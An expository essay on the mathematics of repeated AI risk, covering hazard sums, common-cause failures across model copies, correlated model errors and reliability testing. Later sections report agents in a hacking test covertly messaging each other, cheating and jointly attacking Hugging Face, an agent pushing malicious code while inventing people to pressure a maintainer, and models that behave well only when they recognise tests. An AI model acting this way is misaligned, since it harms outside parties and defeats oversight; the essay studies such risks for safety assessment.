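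*Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) proves a version for finite runs, in which the chance of seeing no harm while the conditional probabilities add up to t or more is at most e^(−t). The proof deals with histories that shrink from one step to the next, but the calculation also works for histories that grow.

The argument uses another fair game. A player starts with 1 and bets everything on each action being harmless. A harmless action multiplies the player's money by 1/(1 − r_n), and a harm reduces it to zero. Since (1 − r_n) × 1/(1 − r_n) = 1, each bet leaves the expected amount unchanged, and the average over all runs stays at 1. Because 1/(1 − r_n) is at least e^(r_n), a player who has seen no harm while the r_n added up to t has at least e^t. The player's money is never negative, so it can reach e^t with probability at most e^(−t), because otherwise those cases alone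 would push the average above 1. The probability of seeing no harm while the r_n add up to t is therefore also at most e^(−t).

Suppose a monitoring program assigns each action of an AI agent a probability of terminal harm and keeps a running total. If the probabilities are correct, there is at most a 5% chance that, after a given number of actions, the total is 3 or more and the agent has caused no such harm. An operator who sees a total of 10 and no such harm should suspect that the program overstates the risk.

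We rarely know r_n exactly, but a minimum for each action is enough, provided the minimums have an infinite sum. They can vary from action to action and even approach zero. A lemma in *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) also allows an exceptional set of histories at each action where the minimum need not hold. If the probabilities of these sets have a finite sum and the minimums still have an infinite sum, harm almost surely occurs infinitely often.

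The conclusion still holds if the minimum risk fails with probability 1% at action 1, 0.5% at action 2 and half as much each time after that, because these probabilities have a finite sum. A 10% chance that engineers make the system permanently safe would change the conclusion. The minimum then fails with probability 10% at every later action, so the probabilities have an infinite sum and the lemma no longer applies. Up to 10% of runs may escape the harm.

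### Bruss's counterpart and the choice of checkpoints

Calculating a hazard for every action is often impractical. In *A counterpart of the Borel-Cantelli lemma* (1980), F. Thomas Bruss published a criterion that lets us look at longer stretches of actions instead. It concerns events that can only grow, such as "harm has occurred by action n". Once one of these events has happened, all the later ones have happened too, so if any of them happens, infinitely many do. Bruss replaces independence with this property, and remarks that one can often assume it without losing generality.

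For these events, harm is almost sure if and only if there are checkpoints t_1 < t_2 < t_3 < … such that the chances of harm by the next checkpoint, given no harm by the current one, add up to infinity. Biró and Curbelo use the product identity to prove the version with a checkpoint after every action. The same proof works for stretches of any length, because surviving to a checkpoint means surviving each stretch before it.

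The choice of checkpoints doesn't change the chance of surviving forever, so it doesn't change the verdict, but some choices make the calculation much easier. Suppose an AI trading agent starts with a reserve of $10 million, and each trade wins or loses $1 million with equal probability. The terminal harm is ruin, when the reserve reaches zero. The hazard is zero for the first nine trades and for every odd-numbered trade after that, so it has no positive lower bound. For the remaining trades, the hazard depends on every path the reserve could have taken without reaching zero.

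With checkpoints, a rough estimate is enough. After t trades the reserve is at most x million dollars, where x = 10 + t. Over the next x² trades, the total gain or loss is typically around x million, and the chance that losses reach x million at some point is at least 30%. If the actual reserve is smaller, ruin is even more likely. So we place the next checkpoint x² trades later. Starting from zero trades, this puts the checkpoints at 100, 12,200, about 149 million trades and so on. The chance of ruin between one checkpoint and the next is always at least 30%, so these chances have an infinite sum and ruin is almost sure.

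Checkpoints this far apart give a poor estimate of the timing. They show only that the chance of surviving 149 million trades is at most 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, when the true figure is about 0.07%.

### What an appeal to dependence has to show

The product identity and the criterion of summable hazards hold whether or not actions are independent. The second lemma assumes independence, so it cannot prove that repeated small risks make harm certain if, as doubters often object, real actions are not independent. Dependence can also make harm more likely. In the pack of cards, it makes harm certain by card 52, while independent draws with the same p_n would leave a 36.4% chance of no harm in 52 draws.

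To show that a system may survive for ever, the objector has to establish that the hazard falls as the clean record lengthens, and fast enough for the hazards to have a finite sum. The trading agent's hazard does fall, because a long record without ruin usually means that the reserve has grown, which makes the next trade less dangerous. The hazard averages about one in 400 per trade between trades 100 and 200, and about one in 3 million between trades 1 million and 2 million. But it falls too slowly for the sum to be finite, so ruin is still almost sure.

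Chung and Erdős give three conditions that together make harm almost surely occur infinitely often, even if a clean record lowers later risks. First, the p_n must have an infinite sum. Second, after a clean record of any length, the chance of harm at sufficiently distant actions must stay above some fixed fraction of its p_n. In their words, the remote past must have "no overwhelming effect on the present". Third, the correlation between pairs of harms must be limited. A clean record that halves all later risks, but never lowers them further, meets the second condition, so harm still almost surely occurs infinitely often if the other two hold.

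The hidden defect violates the second condition, since one harmless action cuts every later risk to zero. Shared flaws in AI systems could have a similar though weaker effect, because the systems that survive are more likely to lack the flaw. A source of risk that persists whatever the record, such as a learning agent's need to keep exploring, would keep the hazard above some minimum and reduce the chance of surviving forever to zero. For a run of planned length, the objector only has to show that the cumulative hazard stays well below 1 until the system retires.

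## Shared flaws, dependent failures and an unknown hazard

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one AI model for a day, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%. Now suppose harm can come only from a flaw that all the copies share, and there is a 0.1% chance that something, such as a misleading notice that every copy reads, sets it off that day. The chance of any harm is then 0.1%, but if it happens, all thousand copies cause harm at once.

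Tests of a single copy would find a risk of 0.1% in both cases. The expected number of harms is also the same, 1,000 × 0.1% = 1. This number always equals the chance of at least one harm times the average number of harms on days that have any. Independent copies cause harm on 63.2% of days, with an average of 1.58 harms on those days, while the shared flaw causes harm on only 0.1% of days but produces 1,000 harms each time.

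Whether the trade is good depends on the harm. If a single copy could do something terminal, the other 999 failures add no further harm, and the shared flaw cuts the risk from 63.2% to 0.1%. If the harm is repairable and the company's engineers can handle up to nine cases a day, independent copies will overwhelm them on about one day in 9 million, while copies with the shared flaw will do so on one day in 1,000.

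The risk from the shared flaw still accumulates if something new can set it off each day. The chance of harm is then 0.1% per day instead of 0.1% per copy, and the chance of at least one harm reaches 63.2% after a thousand days.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have several pumps so that it can lose one safely, but a maintenance error repeated on every pump disables them all. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) attributes such events to a failure cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause affect several components. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, for example.

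Copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), and often the same instructions and tools, so they are more alike than any set of pumps. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation* (2020) treats identical software in a plant's backup systems as a possible cause of failure in all of them, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a model.

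The usual way to measure this is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming. It splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that make the whole group fail, and the beta factor is the common-cause share. It is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and larger when the components share their environment, design or maintenance. The paper tests its methods at 5%, 20% and 50%, which it calls the realistic, poorly separated and stressed scenarios. The next table applies these values to the thousand copies, keeping each copy's total risk at 0.1%.

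| Beta factor | Chance of at least one harm | Chance of a common-cause event that makes all thousand fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.2% | none |
| 5% | 61.3% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 55.1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 39.4% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A beta factor of 5% hardly changes how often something goes wrong. But it makes a day with ten or more harms over 400 times as likely as it would be if the copies were independent, and every copy fails on almost all of those days.

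The rate of common-cause failures is hard to measure. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about common-cause failures. With a beta factor of 5%, the company would see a single-copy failure on most days and a common-cause event about once in 55 years.

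### What pairs of failures can tell us

A tester who can't observe a thousand copies failing together may still be able to estimate how often two of them do. The Chung–Erdős inequality turns such estimates into a minimum chance of harm. Let A_i be the event that action i causes harm, with probability p_i. Then, for any n actions,

P(at least one harm) ≥ (p_1 + … + p_n)² / (sum of P(A_i and A_k) over all i and k)

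The sum on the right covers all n² ordered pairs, including pairs with i = k, for which P(A_i and A_k) is p_i. If N is the number of harms, the numerator is the square of the expected value of N. The denominator is the expected value of N², because N harms form N² ordered pairs.

The proof is short.

1. Let q be the chance of at least one harm, and m the average number of harms in the runs that have any. The expected value of N is then qm.
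2. The average of some squares is never less than the square of the average, so the expected value of N² is at least qm².
3. The ratio is therefore at most q²m²/(qm²), which is q.

The two sides are equal when every run with any harm has the same number of harms. For example, if all n actions cause harm together with probability p and otherwise none does, the numerator is n²p², the denominator is n²p, and the ratio is p, which is the exact probability of any harm. For the thousand independent copies, the ratio is 50.0%, below the true 63.2%.

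The minimum can also be far below the true chance of harm. With a beta factor of 5%, the ratio is 1.9%, but the true chance is 61.3%. The rare days with a thousand harms each contribute a million to N² and so dominate its average. Yet no formula that uses only these single and pair probabilities could give a much higher minimum. Suppose that, with probability 1.9%, a random 52 of the thousand copies fail together, and that otherwise none fails. Every copy and every pair then has almost the same chance of failing as in the beta-factor model, but the chance of any harm is only 1.9%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several failure models that likewise agree on every pair of components and differ only in how failures spread to larger groups.

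Simon Kochen and Charles Stone extended the inequality to endless runs in 1964. As Arthan and Oliva state the theorem, if the p_n have an infinite sum, the probability that harm happens infinitely often is at least the limit superior of the same ratio. The limit superior is the highest value that the ratio keeps reaching or coming close to as n grows.

When one toss decides whether every action causes harm, the ratio is p for every n, and the probability of endless harm is also p. When harms are pairwise independent, the ratio approaches 1, so the theorem includes Erdős and Rényi's result. In the earlier example, where action n causes harm if a single random number U is below 1/n, the ratio falls to zero. The theorem then gives no guarantee of endless harm, which is correct because the harms almost surely stop.

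The theorem is easiest to use when, for some constant C, no two harms occur together more than C times as often as they would if they were independent. If the p_n also have an infinite sum, the ratio approaches at least 1/C, so harm recurs forever with probability at least 1/C. If C is 2, that probability is at least 50%.

The result requires the sum of the probabilities to be infinite. *On the metric theory of inhomogeneous Diophantine approximation* (2020) points out that for pairwise independent events with a finite sum, the ratio can stay well above zero even though almost surely only finitely many of the events occur. If the sum is 1, for example, the ratio has a limit of at least 1/2.

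*On the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and its Generalization* (Feng, Li and Shen, 2009) raises the minimum by giving the events different weights, some of them negative. In its example, three events repeat forever in turn, namely A, B, and both together. If A and B are independent faults, each present in a system with probability 1/2, the unweighted ratio is 56.8%. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, it is 75%, which is exactly the chance that the system has at least one fault and so fails forever.

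The theorem also doesn't determine when the harm will come. Arthan and Oliva construct a sequence of events whose probabilities are computable, yet no program can calculate, for every margin, how many actions are enough to bring the chance of harm within that margin of the theorem's minimum.

### How far the errors of language models coincide

Most of the evidence on dependent failures in AI comes from wrong answers to test questions, because these are plentiful and easy to score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

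Models' errors matched more often if the models came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had errors that matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for these shared features. If this holds for serious failures, progress in AI could lower the risk of each action while raising the share of failures that happen together.

These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) instead measures how often both are wrong at once, using 21 AI judges, which are language models set up to check other models' output. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.36, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judges always fail together. It was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families.

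For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. For 21 judges and a correlation of 0.36, it gives about 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds 2.0 to 2.5 for nine judges from seven families. More judges would add little, because at a correlation of 0.36 the formula never exceeds 2.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that independent evidence can't grow without limit while errors remain positively correlated.

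If the same correlation held for two systems that each fail 0.1% of the time, one would fail in about 36% of the cases in which the other did. But the judges' errors were common, and common errors often coincide because some questions are hard. Rare, serious failures may have other causes, so their correlation could be higher or lower.

The errors are also far from fully shared. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on just 0.003% of questions, even if each model was wrong half the time. Any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the 1.6%, because correct answers would be marked wrong.

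Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms rank applicants independently at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm ranks them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% get no interview. Some of these applicants may be poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

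### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, describes how hundreds of AI agents did the same harmful thing together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

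The agents had several things in common. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026) puts the share of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, at roughly 5% in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the findings. An unintended defect in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, which gave those agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat. All the agents had access to the same software service and could reach each other through it.

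The beta-factor model describes a cause that affects every component at once. In this incident, agents also influenced each other. One agent found a weakness, another confirmed it, and hundreds then joined the attack. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. But participants made up at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. An agent's conditional risk therefore depended heavily on what other agents had already done.

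This kind of influence can raise the expected number of harms as well as cluster them. Each of the thousand copies at the start of this section had a 0.1% risk, whether or not they shared a flaw. But an agent that can learn from others may do things it could never do alone. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached on their own. Tests of isolated agents would have missed this part of the risk.

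Blocking one route to failure did not remove the agents' underlying tendency to message each other. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had already been leaving each other notes through the same service in May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, and on July 8 the agents found another way to use it for messages.

METR's counts are approximate. Its data lacked a small part of the activity, and there was so much data that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident also can't give us a failure rate. It may count as about 700 harmful agent runs, but it is closer to a single event when estimating how often such attacks happen.

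### When nobody knows the risk

Uncertainty about p creates dependence much as a shared flaw does. Suppose every action of a system has the same risk p, and the outcomes are independent given p, but the operator doesn't know p. If the first action is harmless, a low p becomes more likely, so the operator becomes more confident that the second will be harmless too.

The operator's survival probability is the average of (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each value is. If p has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 10^−5, its average is one in a million. Over a million actions, harm is almost certain if p is 10^−5 and impossible if p is 0, so the overall chance of harm is 10.0%. If p were known to be one in a million, the chance would be 63.2%.

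The next table adds a third case, in which p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and two in a million. The average p is one in a million in every column.

| Number of actions | p known to be 10^−6 | 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 10^−5 | Anywhere from 0 to 2 × 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
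| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | 10.0% | 99.5% |

In a short run, only the average p matters, but in a long run the chance of survival depends on how likely p is to be very small. Uncertainty about a fixed p never makes harm more likely than if p were known to equal its average, because the curve of (1 − p)^n against p bends upwards. A p below the average therefore raises the chance of survival by more than a p the same distance above the average lowers it.

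If p is fixed at any value above zero, an endless run is sure to meet the harm, so the chance of surviving forever is the probability that p is exactly zero. By the hazard criterion, the operator's hazards have a finite sum only if the operator assigns a positive probability to p = 0.

An operator who knows nothing about the risk per action, p, might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of completing n actions without harm, (1 − p)^n, then averages 1/(n + 1), the same as in the earlier example of independent risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Harm is therefore certain in an endless run, but the average wait for it is infinite.

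A uniform prior is a strange description of what we know about an AI system, because it gives a 99% chance that p is above 1%. More often, we are unsure of p's order of magnitude. Suppose p lies between 10^−12 and 10^−3, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average p is then about one in 21,000. If we knew that p equaled this average, harm within a million actions would be all but certain, but under this uncertainty the chance is only 36%. It rises to 99% after a trillion actions.

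### A falling risk and a falling estimate

A clean record can make the estimated hazard fall without making the system any safer. In the example with a 90% chance that p is zero, the operator's estimate starts at one in a million. After a million harmless actions, it is about one in 20 billion, because a system with p = 10^−5 would almost certainly have caused harm by then. But if p is in fact 10^−5 and the operator has been lucky, the next action is as dangerous as the first.

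If the risk per action p is fixed but unknown, and the operator starts with a uniform prior over it, the operator's estimated hazard for each successive action, given no harm so far, is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Independent actions whose risks really fall in this way have the same hazards. As long as no harm has happened, the operator can't tell from the record whether the risk is falling or only the estimate is.

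The first harm changes this. Suppose it comes at the thousandth action, the operator repairs the damage, and the system carries on unchanged. If the risk is falling, the risk of the next action is 1 in 1,002, and the operator should expect about seven more harms in the next million actions. If p is fixed, the harm raises the estimated risk of the next action to 1 in 501, and the operator should expect about 2,000 more harms in the next million. If the first harm is terminal, the operator cannot make this comparison.

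A system can carry a fixed risk per action even if nothing inside it is random. A model may always give the same answer to the same question and still fail on one question in a million. If users keep sending new questions, chosen independently of each other, the risk accumulates exactly as it does for a machine that fails at random. But repeating a question that the model has already answered safely adds no risk.

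Updates provide such an opportunity. Suppose a company replaces its model every month, and each version has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that gives it a risk of 10^−5 per action. Each version carries out a million actions. If the flaws arise independently, the chance of at least one harm over the year is 71.8%. If the company instead keeps the first version all year, the chance is 10% for the same number of actions. Real versions inherit much of their training and code from earlier ones, so the true chance with monthly updates probably lies between these two figures. The old version's clean record is still some evidence that the new version is safe, but weaker evidence than if the model had stayed the same.

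### Can the risk be exactly zero?

In the 90/10 example, the chance of harm stays at 10% forever only because the other 90% of the probability is on a p of exactly zero. If that 90% were on a p of 10^−15 instead, the chance of harm would still be 10% after a million actions, but it would be 67% after 10^15 actions, and harm would be certain in an endless run.

We can reasonably claim that some systems have zero risk of causing a particular harm. A pocket calculator can't wipe a hospital's records, because it isn't connected to them. This claim is much harder to make about an AI agent with access to the records, because it would have to hold for every instruction the agent might receive, every document it might read and every tool somebody might later connect to it.

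How language models produce text is another reason for doubt. A model samples each token from a probability distribution, and the usual formula gives every token a probability above zero. Any harmful command therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the operator filters it out. Many services discard the least likely tokens, which can rule out a command after one prompt but not after another.

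The 90/10 calculation gives the right answer for a run of planned length, where a chance of 10^−100 is practically zero, but not for an endless run.

Evidence of safety also has to cover every cause of the harm. Good evidence that a model has no dangerous tendency doesn't rule out a stolen password or a faulty disk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the flaw is absent, but other causes add a risk of 10^−8 per action. After a million actions, the chance of harm is 10.9%, just above the 10% chance that the flaw is present. After 100 million, it is 67%. Unless the risks from these other causes add up to a finite total over all actions, harm is certain in an endless run even if the model is perfectly safe.

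## Measuring an AI system's hazard and whether it is constant

An operator needs an estimate of the hazard to apply any of these results. The obvious way to get one is to run the system many times in a test and count the harms. For serious harms the count is usually zero, which is consistent with many values of p, so the tester can only estimate an upper limit on p.

### What a clean test rules out

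Suppose the tests are independent and each has the same probability p of harm. As worked out earlier, the chance of at least one harm reaches 95% after about 3/p tests. If p were above about 3/n, n tests would produce at least one harm with a probability of 95% or more. So if n tests produce no harm, p is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. The bound is 1% after 300 tests without harm and 0.1% after 3,000. If one of the n tests causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

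The 95% means that if p is above 3/n, a tester who follows the rule will wrongly declare it lower at most 5% of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what we believed about p before the test.

Showing that p is below 10^−9 takes 3 billion clean tests. At one test per second this would take 95 years, but a developer can run 10,000 copies of a model in parallel and finish in three and a half days. That many tests is therefore feasible for short queries, but hardly for agent runs that last for hours. A person or program must also check the 3 billion outputs. If the checker notices only half of the harms, the upper bound on p after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

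Faulty tests can make an agent's failure rate look higher than it is. In January 2026, METR estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to find out which tasks an AI agent can complete 99% of the time. The rule of three also gives 300 for a 1% failure rate. The share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect agent might never score above 98%.

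The test also has to cover many more actions than the use it is supposed to justify. To keep the chance of harm below 1% over m actions, p must be below about 0.01/m, and showing this takes about 300 × m tests with no harm. To justify one year of use, a service that handles 1.1 trillion messages a year would need 330 trillion test messages, or 300 years of its traffic.

### The experience with ultra-reliable software

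A civil airliner's critical systems must usually have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, also uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a flight-control program receives ten inputs a second and can have at most a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, its risk per input can be at most 2.8 × 10^−15. At that limit, one copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for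 an average of 114 years before the first failure.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that work slowly and can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a day, the wait falls to 1.3 years. The reduction depends on how much faster the tests run than the real use. Running many copies of a language model speeds up testing, but the company also runs many copies to serve its customers, which speeds up the real use too.

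Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not make testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

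Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for time t_0 without failure will run for a further time t is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more clean hours requires a record of a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a planned run, the clean record must be 99 times as long as the run. The rule of three required a record about 300 times as long because it uses the highest p that the test has not ruled out, whereas this formula averages over all values of p.

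A developer's reputation is limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If n earlier products all met their safety target and we began with no opinion, the chance that the next one does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because a new product usually differs from the old ones in ways that nobody can measure.

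### Conservative Bayesian inference

An observer with a strong prior belief in the system's safety can draw stronger conclusions from the same record, but few people could defend a detailed probability distribution over p. With *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), the assessor needs to state only one or two beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the software contains no fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method updates every prior consistent with those beliefs on the clean record and reports the lowest resulting chance of surviving the next m actions.

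When the only stated belief is a confidence θ that p is zero, the most pessimistic prior is simple. It puts probability θ on zero and all the rest on a single positive value q, a result that *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits to Strigini and Povyakalo. After n clean actions, the chance of surviving m more is then

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n)

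and the assessor chooses the q that makes this as small as possible. For θ = 90% and a long clean record, the calculation gives the following limits.

| Length of the next run | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean record | 0.4% |
| As long as the clean record | 2.6% |
| Ten times the clean record | 7.3% |
| Endless | 10% |

If the next run is as long as the clean record, the worst q is about 0.7/n. A much larger q would probably have caused harm already, and a much smaller one would probably cause none in the next n actions. Without the 90% confidence, the chance of harm in that run is 50% by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. With 50% confidence, the chance would be at most 17%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the prior belief, which the assessor has to justify with other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design. Such a belief is hard to justify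 for a language model with billions of weights.

An operator could introduce a system in stages, each adding at most a tenth of the experience already gathered. The chance of harm in each stage would then be at most 0.4%, as in the first row of the table. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind for self-driving cars, developed by Bishop and colleagues and called "confidence bootstrapping". The review also cites work that applies the evidence to a changed version of the software, assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained AI model, that assumption would need its own evidence.

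These calculations treat the tests as independent given p. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts this, more clean tests can lower confidence. In an invented example, a tester is 99% sure that the tests are independent and p is 10^−5. The tester gives the other 1% to the possibility that p is 1% and a defect in the test equipment makes every test repeat the first result. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester is still 99% sure of the first explanation. But a system with p = 10^−5 is very unlikely to pass a million independent tests, while the defective equipment would report a million passes if the first test passed, which has a 99% chance. After a million clean tests, the tester's confidence in the first explanation is therefore only about 0.5%.

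Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if p may be exactly zero, because a perfect system would also pass a million tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear reactor shutdown system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. In this example, tests without failures never reduce the assessor's confidence that p is below 10^−4, although they raise it less than they would if they were independent.

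### Forecasting the worst queries

A harmless answer counts as one pass whether the query had a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues recover some of this lost information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

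A small test may miss much of the risk, because much of it can come from the few queries most likely to produce the harm. A test of 1,000 queries will usually include one of the most dangerous 0.1%, but it will probably miss the most dangerous 0.001%. A deployment of 100,000 queries contains about one of these. If that query has a 10% chance of producing the harm, it adds as much risk as 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance.

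Jones and colleagues estimate the probabilities for these unseen queries using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. In extreme value theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and they assume the Gumbel form. Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

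Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability of the behaviour that one query in that number exceeds. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for one query in 10,000, and about 0.3% for one in a million. The forecast can therefore warn of a behaviour that never came close to occurring in the test.

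Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most of these experiments.

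Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment. The overall average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a release look safer than it is.

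With 1,000 test queries, estimates of the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful output.

A second set of experiments examined harm that no user asks for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

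These forecasts all assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. They also checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to billions covers at least six orders of magnitude, and nobody has enough data to check whether the line stays straight that far.

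### Estimating a harm that no test has produced

The tail may also contain a kind of input with no milder version in the test, such as a secret phrase that makes a model behave harmfully. The ten highest scores would then not reflect that risk. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a more troubling case, in which a model recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them. A long record of good behaviour in tests would then be evidence mainly that the model can recognise them.

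The center therefore wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's internal workings, without having to find an input that causes one. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if a common cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1%. Wrongly assuming independence would then make the estimate too low by 38 orders of magnitude, so the method needs an accurate model of how the features depend on each other.

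The center proposes to build such a model by describing the inputs with a probability distribution and calculating how each layer of the network transforms it. The last layer is a detector that labels the output as catastrophic or not, so the calculation gives the probability of a catastrophic output. One version approximates the activity in each layer with a multivariate normal distribution, which is defined by the average activity of each unit and how strongly each pair of units varies together.

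These methods had not yet outperformed *importance sampling*, in which testers draw dangerous inputs more often than they would occur and then correct the result for the oversampling. The center also says nobody knows how to build a detector with the properties its proposal requires.

### A rate measured in real runs

Some harmful behaviour is frequent enough to measure by counting. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

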